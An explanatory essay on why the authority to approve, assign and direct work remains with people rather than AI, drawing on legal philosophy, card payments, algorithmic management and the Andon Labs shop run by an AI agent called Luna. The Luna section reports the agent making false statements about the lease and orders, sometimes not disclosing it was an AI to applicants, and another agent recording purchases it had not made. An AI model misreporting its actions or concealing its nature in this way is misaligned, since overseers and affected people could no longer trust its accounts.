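# Why approving, assigning and directing work stays with people rather than AI

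## What approving, assigning and directing are

To approve, assign or direct is to change what somebody else may or must do. A manager releases a payment, a dispatcher gives a driver the next job, and a foreman tells a crew where to start. Together the three acts make up directive work, as distinct from the work being directed, such as packing, driving or calculating. Computers have done some directive work for decades, and AI agents (systems that use other software to pursue a goal over many steps) now do more of it. Yet the authority behind the acts remains mostly with people. Separating the several things that "authority" covers helps explain why, because a machine can have one of them without the others.

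### What each act changes

When a warehouse is running short of bottled water, a purchasing clerk draws up an order for forty pallets, and the manager approves it. When the lorry arrives, a supervisor assigns one worker to store the water and directs that worker to clear aisle 7 first.

To authorise or approve an act is to make it permissible when it otherwise would not be. Until the manager approved the order, the clerk had a duty not to send it. Approval only removes that duty. It does not oblige the clerk to send the order, so if a cheaper supplier turns up that afternoon, the clerk can leave the order unsent. The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) called this kind of permission a privilege. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* defines the term this way: a person has a privilege to do something if and only if that person has no duty not to do it.

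Assigning means giving a particular person or system a task and the duty to do it. Before the supervisor spoke, someone had to store the water, but nobody in particular was at fault while it stood in the yard. Now that the supervisor has given one worker the job, that worker is at fault if the water stays there.

To direct someone is to tell them what to do and to intend it as binding, not just as advice. The direction gives the worker a new reason to act. The worker starts with aisle 7 because the supervisor said so, and would have had the same kind of reason to start with aisle 4 if the supervisor had said that instead. Philosophers call such a reason content-independent because it comes from who gave the direction, not from the direction's merits. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that a binding direction also excludes some of the reasons against following it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of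 Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) illustrates his view with a workplace manager. Likewise, the worker may think that starting with aisle 4 would save a trip, but the supervisor's direction replaces that sort of reason. The worker can still refuse if the racking in aisle 7 is about to collapse, because danger is outside the supervisor's authority.

In practice, the acts overlap. "Put the water away, and start with aisle 7" both assigns and directs, and a valid direction creates a duty of its own. Only some people can perform these acts. A passer-by who shouts "clear aisle 7" changes nobody's duties, because he lacks what Hohfeld called a power, the ability to alter one's own or another's rights and duties. Some powers can change other powers. For example, the finance director can lower the amount that the warehouse manager may approve.

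### Orders and advice

The words "clear aisle 7 first" could be either a command or advice. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes complained that people confuse command with counsel because both come in the imperative. One way he distinguished them was that a command benefits the person who gives it, while counsel benefits the person who receives it. That test fits a warehouse badly, because good advice about aisles mostly benefits the firm. His other test, obligation, works better. People can be obliged to do what someone commands, for instance because they agreed to obey, but not what someone merely counsels. Hobbes added that if they do agree to follow the counsel, it is "turned into the nature of a Command".

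Philosophers today draw a similar distinction between theoretical authority, which gives reasons to believe something, and practical authority, which gives reasons to do something. A doctor's diagnosis has theoretical authority. Suppose the warehouse installs planning software that displays the best aisle to clear on a screen. The display is advice, however good, if the worker may ignore it, but it is part of an order if the supervisor has told everyone to follow it. Whether a system's output directs anyone depends on what the people around it have agreed or commanded, so nobody can tell from the output alone.

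### Making a decision, carrying it out and setting the rule

The clerk who sends an approved order carries out a decision that the manager made. People seem to readily distinguish carrying out a decision from making it when the helper is an AI. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of what people want from AI agents at work and in everyday life, participants judged separately how much of the work an AI should do and who should have authority over consequential decisions. The study suggests building agents that do the work but stop for approval at points the user chooses.

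Vague instructions make it harder to separate directing work from carrying it out. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegation to a system as the transfer of authority to execute tasks, but it also observes that agents gain discretion when they have to interpret vague instructions. Similarly, a worker told only to "sort out the water" has to decide a good deal about what to do.

Managers seldom make every decision individually, though. Suppose the finance director sets a rule that the stock system may approve any order under £5,000 for goods with less than ten days' supply left. Each approval the system then gives is real permission, so the order may go out without anyone asking the manager. But the system cannot raise the limit to £6,000 or exempt a favoured supplier, and the director can. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a corresponding distinction in law between primary rules,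 which require or forbid acts, and secondary rules, which set out how people may introduce and change primary rules.

How much the system decides depends on how the director worded the rule. A £5,000 limit leaves it almost nothing to judge. If the rule is "Approve orders that look sensible", the system has to judge nearly everything, so an AI model applying it would in effect be making purchasing policy, even though the director wrote the rule and can withdraw it.

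### Delegating authority and giving it up

Delegating means letting someone or something else decide for you while you remain answerable for the result. A finance director who delegates small orders to a stock system still answers for those orders. An owner who sells a warehouse, by contrast, gives up authority over it. The buyer now decides what to order, and the former owner can't overrule those decisions or be called on to explain them.

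Not everyone uses "delegation" this way. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, use it only when a superior hands over the right to decide and can no longer overrule the decision. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in the Google DeepMind paper *Intelligent AI Delegation*, count a transfer of accountability as part of delegation. The narrower sense used here is closer to *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), where a person gives an AI agent a limited capacity to perceive, decide and act, but keeps the authority that the mandate records.

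Engineers have begun to write such bounds into software. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes two separate digital records for every agent. An ownership record ties the agent to the human responsible for it, and a delegation record gives it a limited right to act. In the paper's example, Alice owns an agent and lets it trade up to $50,000 between two set times, after which the right lapses automatically. Alice's responsibility comes from the ownership record and has no expiry date. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) adds limits that a designer can combine, including a cap on how many times an agent may pass on its authority and a requirement that several people approve the delegation together.

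The person who has the right to decide may not be the one who actually decides. Formal authority is the recognised right to decide, while real authority is actual control over what happens. Aghion and Tirole built an economic model of how a boss can hold formal authority while a subordinate who knows more holds real authority. A warehouse manager with three hundred software-prepared orders to approve before lunch has formal authority over every one, but if the manager clicks through them unread, the software has real authority. Those clicks are nominal approvals, human sign-offs that do not involve the person's own judgement.

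The remaining terms concern what happens when a decision goes wrong. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify what was done, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or suffer a penalty for a wrong. (Hohfeld used "liability" to mean being subject to another's power.) If the forty pallets should have been four, the manager may have to account for the mistake to the director without owing anyone money. A responsibility gap would be a harm for which no person can fairly be blamed, because a machine made the decision.

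### Three familiar machines

When a customer pays by card, the shop's bank usually sends a request through the card network to the bank that issued the card, which approves or declines it, according to *How AI Helps Visa 'Step In' (Smartly) When Issuers Go Offline* in the trade publication PYMNTS. A computer usually gives the answer, and a yes is an approval in the full sense because it allows a payment that could not go through before.

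A card purchase can be approved without the bank's own computer. Under Mastercard's *Transaction Processing Rules* (2024), the chip in a card can approve some purchases on its own, up to a limit. If the bank's answer does not arrive in time, the request goes to a stand-in service that answers in the bank's place. Visa has a similar service, in which an AI model trained on billions of past records approves or declines the purchase. Stand-in approval is at least two decades old, since Mastercard's rules make an exception for banks that were already using an alternative service for certain cards before December 2003.

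The bank sets the limits for these stand-in approvals, but it may not set them below Mastercard's defaults. The general rules also require a bank that issues Mastercard credit cards to approve at least 70 per cent of requests at cash machines. The computer cannot change the bank's limits or Mastercard's. The bank is liable for every payment that the stand-in service approves, whether or not the service checked a PIN.

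British law adds duties towards the customer. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a provider generally has to refund a payment that the customer did not consent to, by the end of the business day after it learns of the payment. Such a payment is "unauthorised" even if the bank's computer applied its rule perfectly, so the bank still pays when the computer approves a thief's purchase. The regulation on the *Payer or payee's liability for unauthorised payment transactions* (2023) lets the provider make the customer bear at most £35 of the loss from a lost or stolen card, subject to exceptions. If the provider refuses a payment, it must notify the customer, give reasons if possible, and explain how to correct any factual mistake behind the refusal, unless the notice would be unlawful. The bank is therefore liable for the refund and accountable for explaining the refusal, though a machine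 made the decision.

Ride-hailing apps assign work to drivers. Tomašev and colleagues describe how software in ride-hailing and logistics allocates and sequences tasks, sets performance measures and enforces norms of behaviour. This is algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate or discipline workers. Often, however, a driver can decline a trip. When that is possible, the trip is an offer, and the driver has no duty to collect the passenger until accepting it. If drivers who decline too often get less work later, the offer comes close to an order. The company sets the matching rule and may change it overnight, while the driver can at most decline the trips it produces. When the app sends a driver to the wrong side of town, driver and passenger complain to the company. The law on what the company owes them, and on whether it employs the driver, varies by country.

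A satnav does not direct a private motorist, although it speaks in imperatives and so looks like the clearest case of a machine giving orders. "Turn left" is a reason to believe that left is the quicker way. The manufacturer wrote the method for ranking routes, but the driver chooses the destination, decides whether to avoid tolls, and can ignore the voice, losing only time. A driver who follows it the wrong way down a one-way street is responsible for the driving, even if there is also a claim against the maker of the map. If a delivery firm orders its drivers to keep to the route on the screen, the firm's order makes the turn binding, as in Hobbes's case of advice that one has agreed to follow. The firm can lift the order and has to answer for having given it.

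### Which part of the authority stays

Machines have long approved payments and assigned work, and they also direct people when an employer's order backs them. They do so under authority that people hold, personally or through companies and public bodies. The question is which parts of that authority stay with people, and why. The parts can be handed over separately. With card payments, the computer can take every individual decision while the bank keeps the power to change the limits and the duty to pay for mistakes. A reason for keeping one part in human hands may therefore not apply to another. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a framework for supply chains, reports that researchers increasingly treat decision authority as a continuum between humans and machines, but a single scale does not show which parts have been handed over.

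The reasons on offer are of quite different kinds:

- Somebody has to explain a decision and face the consequences, and perhaps only a person can.
- Good judgement may not bring a right to give orders. Software that knows best which aisle to clear might still have no standing to make anyone clear it.
- An AI system lacks legal capacity, the ability to hold rights and duties in law, and the law keeps certain posts and powers for those who have it.
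- When an order or approval causes a loss, someone has to be liable for it.
- Some laws demand that a human being take or review certain decisions.
- Organisations have approval limits and chains of command of their own, which they wrote with human employees in mind.
- People may simply prefer that other people decide.

A simpler explanation is that AI is not yet reliable enough. Tomašev and colleagues judge current AI agents to be severely lacking in the capacity for moral decisions, and note that AI models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong. If unreliability were the only reason, people's share of the authority should shrink as the systems improve, and the other reasons would mostly describe a temporary weakness. But a law that reserves a post for a human would exclude even a flawless system until a legislature changed it.

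## How much directive work AI already does

If unreliability were the only reason people kept authority, they should be least willing to give it up where software performs worst. Testing this requires knowing what software already decides. For years, employers have used scoring and scheduling programs to manage parts of workers' days. In 2026, a San Francisco startup went further and put an AI agent in charge of a shop and its staff.

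### Algorithmic management in ordinary firms

The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) draws on a survey of managers at more than 6,000 firms in six countries. In the United States, 90 per cent of the firms used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79 per cent in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40 per cent in Japan. A firm with one tool counts whether that tool assigns every job or only monitors workers, so the figures measure how common the tools are but give little indication of how much authority the tools have.

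AI systems sometimes have a great deal of real authority. The Contrarian recounts that in August 2020 an Amazon delivery driver named Normandin began to get stops before dawn at locked apartment complexes, and at delivery lockers that would not open. He spent half an hour on the company's support line trying to resolve them, and his ratings sank. Weeks later he received a dismissal letter that cited his scores. His manager had no part in the decision. Amazon had formal authority, because it chose to act on the ratings and could have stopped, but the software had real authority over the dismissal. One driver's story doesn't show how often this happens.

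Some managers ask a chatbot whether to fire someone. They are taking advice if they weigh its answer before deciding, but their approval is only nominal if they copy the answer into a letter. Fortune (2025) reported that many more companies had talked about how they wanted staff to use language models than had written coherent guidelines. By then, Colorado had passed a law on how employers may use AI in decisions about employees, and California's legislators were working on bills.

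### What AI agents could take over

Surveys of current use can't show how much more AI agents could do. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *The Delegation Divide*, tried to estimate this with what they call the Agent Delegability Index. They took 18,796 task statements from O\*NET, a US government database of what people do in each occupation, and had two AI models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, rate every one. The models had to judge how much of the task a publicly available agent of October 2026 could carry out, with software and web access but no body. There were four levels:

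- No meaningful role.
- Augmentation: a person does the task and the AI helps step by step.
- Partial delegation: the agent completes substantial parts alone, but a person still has to do at least one essential step or check and correct the work.
- Full delegation: the agent finishes the whole task, and the person only assigns it and accepts the result.

The models disagreed on about a third of the tasks, and the researchers used the lower rating for those. They then weighted the tasks by importance and frequency, and the occupations by employment in 146 countries. By this measure, 35.2 per cent of task time worldwide is at least partly delegable and 2.5 per cent is fully delegable.

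Managers come out highest of the nine occupational groups. Tasks at partial delegation or above make up 81.8 per cent of their task weight, against 78.3 per cent for clerical workers and 69.9 per cent for professionals. But managers have very little at full delegation, where clerical workers lead by a wide margin. So the models' view is that an agent could do a large part of most managerial tasks and finish hardly any. Task length may be one reason. Full delegation was likeliest for tasks that take a person about twelve minutes, and longer tasks tend to bundle several steps. If one of those steps is a sign-off by a person, the whole task stays at partial delegation. (The minutes are also the models' estimates.)

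For each task, the models also flagged any of four barriers that applied. Physical means that the task needs a body. Accountability means that law, licence or professional liability requires a human to perform the task or sign for it. Trust means that the task depends on in-person trust, care or persuasion, and access means that it needs systems, data or places that an agent would not normally reach. For managers, the models flagged access on 74.0 per cent of task weight, trust on 51.6 per cent and accountability on 35.5 per cent. For clerical workers, they flagged trust on 18.0 per cent and accountability on only 10.8 per cent.

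The three figures for managers add up to 161 per cent, so many tasks must carry more than one flag, and nobody can tell from the figures which barrier is decisive. For example, a payroll task that needs a human signature would still need one if the firm gave an agent access to its payroll system. Often an agent cannot reach a system because nobody has given it a login, and giving it one is an act of authorisation. For digital work, then, lack of access, the most common barrier in management, may partly reflect people's choice not to grant permission.

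These numbers are AI models' judgements of one-sentence descriptions of jobs. The world figure would be 35.3 per cent using Sonnet's ratings alone and 51.4 per cent using Haiku's alone. The ratings also depend on the wording of the prompt. When the instructions told Sonnet that it was a coding agent with tools, the share of a 1,500-task sample that it rated at partial delegation or above rose from 37.6 to 56.8 per cent, which is a larger difference than the gap between managers and professionals.

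People also checked the models' ratings, though less thoroughly than the researchers had planned. The registered design had three people rating 1,500 tasks each, but the researchers dropped it because of time and cost. Instead, Jiménez Londoño led a group of students who rated 300 tasks without seeing the models' ratings. The group chose the same level as the models on 71.0 per cent of tasks. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement. Nobody recorded which student rated which task, so it is impossible to tell how much the students disagreed with each other.

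Where the human and model ratings differed, it was mostly over supervision. The human raters put 50 tasks at full delegation, and the models put 42 of those at partial. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño interpret both ratings as meaning that an agent could carry out such tasks from end to end, and the difference as being about whether a person still had to check the result.

In the index, even full delegation leaves a person to assign the task and accept the result, so the index can't show whether AI could take over those two acts. The 81.8 per cent figure is also not the share of approving, assigning and directing that an agent could do, because managers also write reports and draw up budgets, and many people who assign work are not managers.

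### A shop with an AI manager

The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that Andon Labs opened in April 2026 with an AI agent called Luna in charge. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents in real businesses, signed a three-year lease and told Luna to open a shop and make a profit, giving it $100,000, a company card and internet access. Luna picked the stock, set the prices and hours, and hired the staff. It advertised on Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone, and offered some of them work after one call of five to fifteen minutes. It turned down computer science students for lack of retail experience, and it didn't always tell applicants it was an AI unless they asked.

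*On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, lists decisions from one week that no human approved beforehand, including changes to employees' schedules and orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards. Luna told Sherwood News in *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market* that it asks people at Andon Labs to approve large spending, policy shifts and changes to opening hours. It also said that one of them, Leah Stamm, had told it to stop deferring everything and "make the call". If so, the people were trying to give the agent more authority than it was using.

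Luna's own statements are weak evidence of its authority. *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions*, an entry in the OECD's incident database, lists false statements Luna made about signing the lease and ordering products. Better evidence comes from a day in June when Luna was offline. Two visitors from a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division tried to buy mugs, but the employee on duty could not take cash or a card because nobody had authorised them to. The Next Web reports that the purchase took about two weeks of emails.

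The dismissal began with a rule in the employee handbook that Luna wrote. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to termination, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). One worker then came late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna formally logged only six of the 17, according to TechFeed, and the worker once opened the shop 68 minutes late while alone on shift. The handbook was no longer in the material Luna was working from. The Star reports that Luna routinely forgave the lateness before the dismissal, while Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports escalating warnings and extra training. Both may be true if the warnings were informal.

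Eventually a member of Andon Labs' staff stepped in and asked Luna to search its memory for the guidelines and consider whether the worker was the right fit. Luna recommended a formal warning. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* reports that staff then told Luna the worker had already had warnings, and that it agreed to dismissal after more prompting. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out in August. Pirate Wires (2026) reports that Luna had advised leaving the conversation to a human.

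Sorting the steps by who had the right to decide and who actually decided gives this:

| Step | Formal authority | Real authority |
|---|---|---|
| Leasing the shop and setting its goal | Andon Labs | Andon Labs |
| Ordering stock, setting prices | Andon Labs, which delegated it to Luna | Luna |
| Choosing staff and changing their shifts | Andon Labs, which delegated it to Luna | Luna |
| Writing the attendance policy | Andon Labs, as the employer | Luna |
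| Enforcing the policy | Andon Labs, which delegated it to Luna | Nobody for weeks, then Andon Labs' staff and Luna |
| Deciding on the dismissal | Andon Labs, as the employer | Andon Labs' staff and Luna |
| Telling the worker | Andon Labs | Andon Labs |

The dismissal is the hardest row to fill in. Staff raised the question, raised it again when Luna gave a milder answer, and could have refused whatever it recommended. That looks much like managers steering an adviser. But Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson said the company would step in over an illegal or unethical decision, and did not consider this one to be either. If the company vetoed decisions only on those grounds, Luna would normally be the one to choose between a warning and a dismissal. Nobody tested whether the worker would have kept the job had Luna stuck to its warning, which would settle who made the decision.

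Andon Labs replayed the scenario with other models. It said the most advanced ones reached the same verdict and weaker ones hesitated more. If the replays included the staff's prompts, they show how models respond to those prompts, but not whether any would have acted without them.

Andon Labs also called this the first time, to its knowledge, that an AI boss had fired a human employee. Yet Luna had less authority over its employee's job than Amazon's far simpler software had over Normandin's. Luna also had little control over the working day. A colleague of the dismissed worker told Pirate Wires that the job was the easiest he had ever had and that his supervisor was "a damn near non-entity".

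The staff legally work for Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. A union would therefore have to bargain with the company, although Luna told Sherwood News that the union would bargain with Luna, as the shop's owner and operator. The company has a stake in how this looks, since *Andon Labs*, its page on the site of the startup investor Y Combinator, describes its aim as autonomous organisations "without humans in the loop". Its boasts deserve some discount for that reason, but its admission that Luna needed reminding is more believable because it runs counter to that aim.

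Andon Labs runs a café in Stockholm along the same lines, with an agent called Mona. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Mona advertised for baristas, interviewed them and made the offers, and that the café passed a Swedish labour inspection. Mona also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the baristas objected, it suggested a high-speed oven, and they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. It applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit with a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent the sketch back. In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Willison (2026) objected that suppliers and police officers had not agreed to take part in the experiment, and argued that a human operator should stay in the loop for outbound actions that affect other people.

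### Recommendations that people must justify leaving

AI can direct people without formally being their boss. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 workers in the United States for about 90 minutes each and sorted the AI systems they used into three roles. Doctors had an assistant, which suggested diagnoses or flagged anomalies while they kept the final say. Bank staff had an arbiter, which approved or refused loans and left them to explain the decision to the customer. For the other five interviewees, among them a recruiting director, a marketing manager and two crew members at a chain, the researchers classed the AI as a manager because the workplace expected people to follow the system's output and to justify any departure from it.

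The recruiting director still has the right to choose candidates, but the AI's recommendation now comes first, and "if you disagree, you have to explain yourself to the team". Agreeing needs no explanation, so following the software takes less effort than arguing. Much of the real authority has moved to the software as a result, even though nobody has ordered the director to obey or rewritten the job description. A doctor who got the same recommendation from the same model could remain in charge if overriding it were an ordinary part of the job.

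The shift can also reverse. One crew member said that staff follow the scheduling system for a while after someone comes in to check, then go back to doing what they want. A supply chain analyst complained that people who ignore the system's output break the plan for everyone else.

Five interviews can show how a recommendation comes to work almost like an order, but not how common this is. The OECD's survey can't show that either, because it counts tools but doesn't measure how hard it is to say no to them.

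### How much of what is left is due to unreliability

Much of people's work at Andon Market was fixing Luna's mistakes. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on sale. It tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan, and it lost the staff rota the day after opening. Before a conference in June, another Andon Labs agent took orders from about 25 journalists at once, recorded purchases it had not made, and bought everything the night before the event began. Petersson told Lichtenberg that the agent is very good at a single task but gets overwhelmed by a hundred in parallel.

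These faults may well be temporary. Andon Labs had earlier worked with Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, on an AI-run shop in Anthropic's lunchroom, which lost money at first. With a newer model and better tools, the loss-making weeks largely disappeared, though Anthropic still found the agent naive about contracts and imposters. By June, Petersson doubted that humans could run a vending machine much better than AI, and he guessed that AI was two years from running something like Walmart and five from running health care. He has a product to promote, but the direction he predicts is plausible. Luna's model has also changed since the summer. Reports of the dismissal name it as Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a photograph for KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, published on 2 December, shows Claude Fable 5.2 on the shop's screen.

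AI's unreliability probably explains most of the human checking that remains for routine decisions in a small business. If the model kept track of its handbook and its kitchen, nobody would need to remind it of the handbook, and the baristas would not need to intervene over the eggs. Willison argues for approving outbound actions mostly because errors can harm outsiders, so his argument would also weaken as errors became rarer.

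Reliability is a weaker explanation of who gets authority in the first place. Amazon's software could end a man's work even though it did not take the locked buildings into account. Two bank managers interviewed by Lee and colleagues described applicants who went bankrupt after medical bills or natural disasters. The underwriting system seemed to miss such circumstances, and the managers had few ways to correct it, but it kept making decisions. Reliability matters, but firms seem willing to hand decisions to mediocre software when its mistakes do them little harm or when the harm falls on someone else.

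Better models might also need closer oversight when they dismiss workers. Luna was too lenient, and Petersson said a human manager would have fired the worker much earlier. He also warned that developers increasingly train models "to be more ruthless and follow goals". An agent that never lost the handbook and pursued only profit might dismiss people as soon as the policy allowed. An employer that disliked this would want to review dismissals even if the agent made no mistakes about the facts or the rules.

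The Agent Delegability Index can't show how much of the remaining human share is due to AI's weaknesses and how much to principle, because unreliability is not one of its four barriers. The models did have to take quality into account when they chose a level. The accountability flag roughly shows where even a flawless agent would face legal, licensing or liability obstacles. It covers about a third of managers' task weight, so the models judged that most of managers' work has no such obstacle.

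Andon Labs qualified its rule that no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone with the words "For now", so it evidently expects to relax its reviews, which it can do by changing its own policy. It cannot hand over its role as tenant and employer the same way, because someone has to owe the rent and the wages, and Luna still could not owe either after its model was replaced with a better one.

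## The argument from accountability

An old argument for keeping authority with people applies to any computer, however capable. It appears on a single page usually attributed to a 1979 IBM training course. The page begins "A computer can never be held accountable" and concludes "Therefore a computer must never make a management decision".

Nobody has traced the page to IBM for certain. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, believes that a Twitter user called @bumblebike first shared the image, in February 2017. The user said it came from internal training in 1979. Someone had found the original among their father's work papers, and a flood destroyed it in 2019. Jonty Wareing, who was also looking for the source, wrote to IBM's archives, and the archivist reported several unsuccessful searches. Branch offices apparently often produced material that never reached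 the archives, so the page's absence there is weak evidence against the attribution. Still, the attribution rests on one person's account and a photograph. IBM's website now credits the line to "IBM Training Manual, 1979" above *AI decision-making*, an article in which Bonderud (2025) answers "Maybe" to whether AI should make management decisions.

### The missing premise

The conclusion doesn't follow from the first sentence alone. Nobody can hold a pocket calculator accountable either, and that is no reason to stop it adding up. The argument needs a premise that connects deciding with being accountable:

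1. Nobody can ever hold a computer accountable.
2. Whoever or whatever makes a management decision must be the one who is accountable for it.
3. Therefore a computer must never make a management decision.

The second line makes the argument valid. But a weaker premise would be easier to accept: that *somebody* must be accountable for every management decision. This implies only that a computer must not make a decision unless somebody is accountable for what it does.

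"Make a decision" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to formal or real authority. If the rule covers only formal authority, a firm can obey it by hiring someone to approve whatever the software prepares.

### How far a computer can be accountable

In Bovens's definition, accountability involves explaining a decision, being judged on it and facing consequences. Software could already do some of the explaining in 1979. In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), the philosopher James Moor described MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on drugs for bacterial infections. He reported that it worked from more than 200 rules, each linking a set of conditions to a conclusion, and that it could show a doctor how it had reached its advice.

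Today's AI agents explain themselves more fluently, but when someone asks a language model why it did something, it writes a new text that may not match what produced the action. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) calls such explanations "a post-hoc mirage" and urges policymakers to rely on records that the surrounding software captures at the time. Luna's false statements about signing the lease support this advice. But people also make up reasons after the event, and their questioners check the answers against emails and receipts. An agent with complete logs might leave more evidence to check than most managers do.

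People can also judge whether an AI's decisions were good. This may even be easier than judging a person's decisions, because testers can give a model the same case many times, much as Andon Labs replayed the lateness case with other models. Challenging a decision is harder. In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the American Philosophical Association's blog, Trystan Goetze compares two people who apply for a loan. One deals with a human adviser, and can ask for reasons, mention being a student, and complain to the adviser's supervisor. The other deals with software that cannot process anything its designers did not provide for. Language models have weakened that contrast, since they can process "I'm a student" in almost any wording. But a model can change the decision only if the bank allows it to.

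Consequences are the hardest part of holding a machine accountable. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagined docking an intelligent weapon's wages, restraining it, giving it electric shocks or destroying it. He argued that none of this would be punishment unless the machine suffered in such a way that we would owe it recompense if it were innocent. He doubted that any machine ever would. If one did, it would count as a moral person, and sending it to war in a soldier's place would still put a person's life at risk.

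Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* that besides punishing, sanctions can deter, correct a system or take a faulty one out of service. A court could cut an agent off from the network or empty its account, whether or not the agent feels anything. Such sanctions are hard to enforce because an agent might copy itself and obtain new credentials, much as the owners of an indebted company sometimes close it and start again under another name. Luna's case is a simpler version of the problem, because a penalty imposed now for the August dismissal would probably fall on a different model from the one that recommended the dismissal.

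It is therefore too strong to say that AI can never be held accountable. Today's AI systems can supply part of an explanation and people can assess their work, but the consequences nearly always fall on someone other than the AI. This is partly because the necessary institutions are missing. Leibo and colleagues suggest that agents might have to register and hold capital or insurance against the damage they cause, so that claimants could collect compensation.

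### Whether an accountable owner is enough

There are plenty of counterexamples to the premise that whoever makes a decision must also be accountable for it. If a dog bites a postman, people ask the owner why it was off the lead. If a bank's computer wrongly approves a payment, the bank refunds it. The owner and the bank answer for what they allowed, kept or set up, even though neither made the decision that caused the harm.

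Companies are a more complicated case because they can pay compensation and lose a licence, but need people to explain their decisions. If a company handed every decision to software and kept nobody who understood the software, it could still compensate a dismissed worker but might be unable to tell him why he lost his job. Large organisations already have a similar problem. Guy Pearce, a consultant whom Bonderud interviewed, warned that when everyone in a company shares accountability, often nobody has any. An accountable owner is enough only if the owner can explain decisions as well as pay compensation, so it helps to name the person who will explain them.

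Leibo and colleagues think that even requiring every AI to have an owner or guardian would not be enough. An owner might avoid liability by arguing that they neither controlled nor foresaw the decision, or there might be no owner to find. They imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then does some harm. Under maritime law, when a ship's owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, a court can arrest the ship itself and sell it to meet a claim. Leibo and colleagues propose treating ownerless agents similarly, by seizing their funds or their software.

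This could matter a great deal for AI agents that trade on their own account. It matters less for an AI boss, because someone has to pay the wages, and the staff will notice if nobody does. At work, the more likely problem is an employer who is easy to find but blames the software. Leibo and colleagues' other worry therefore matters more here, and the remedy is to reject that excuse, which the law does through liability.

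### Judging computers by their competence

Moor's paper appeared in the same year as the supposed IBM course, and its conclusion was nearly the opposite. He agreed that computers were not legally or morally responsible for anything, and wrote that "One cannot sue a computer." But he thought they could make decisions, and that whether they should make a particular kind of decision depended largely on evidence of how well they made it.

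He separated the power to make a decision from the ability to make it. Many people may be able to make presidential decisions, but only one at a time has the power. People can give a computer power in the same way, and should first ask for evidence of its ability. Its record is enough evidence when the standards are clear. If someone routinely picks winning horses, it hardly matters whether they can explain how. Justifications matter more when the standards are fuzzy, as when a professor grades essays. The standards in MYCIN's field were partly fuzzy, since experts disagreed about treatments, but in a preliminary evaluation experts found 75 per cent of its recommendations acceptable.

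Most decisions about staff also have fuzzy standards. Nobody can compile a list of correct dismissals to score an AI manager against, so people would have to rely heavily on its stated reasons to judge its decisions. Those judgments would be unreliable if its stated reasons often differed from its actual ones.

Moor rejected three rules that sound sensible:

- Computers should never make decisions that people want to make. But a computer might diagnose so much better than doctors that insisting on human choice would cost lives.
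- Computers should never make decisions that people make better. But some work is so dull or dangerous that sparing people from it is worth a little competence.
- Computers should never make decisions that people cannot override. But if computers drove more safely than people, and accidents soared whenever someone took the wheel, it might be better to prevent people from taking it.

He kept only one prohibition, that computers should never decide our basic goals and values or how to rank them. We judge every other decision by those goals, so we would have nothing by which to judge a computer's change to them. He thought this would restrict computers very little, because people rarely change their basic goals.

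It may restrict them more than he expected. Andon Labs told Luna to make a profit and left it to write an attendance policy and decide how much lateness to forgive. Weighing a worker's livelihood against a shop's opening hours is a small case of ranking values, and vague instructions leave many such choices to the AI.

Moor also argued that people have a continuing duty to ask how competent the computer is, how that competence has been demonstrated, and why using it is better than using a person. He feared that economic pressure would discourage them from asking. In one of his examples, a company spokesman announces that a computer has decided on a 20 per cent layoff, when it has only identified the 20 per cent of employees with the least seniority. The announcement hides the fact that people decided how many jobs to cut and whose should go first.

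However, competence doesn't remove the need for accountability. As Goetze points out, even the most accurate system makes some errors, and someone has to answer to the people those errors affect. The system's average accuracy does little for a worker it dismisses by mistake. Moor's test is better for deciding which tasks to delegate than who should be accountable afterwards.

### The responsibility gap

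Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that, with learning machines, it is often unfair to hold someone responsible for a decision they neither made nor foresaw. On his account, people are responsible only for what they control, and control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator by providing a manual. Anyone who uses the machine as described accepts responsibility for the results, and the maker remains responsible for defects.

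A machine that keeps learning after delivery does not fit this division. Matthias imagined a lift system that adapts to traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour, at considerable cost to the business. The maker could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since delivery. The incident was not a defect either, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

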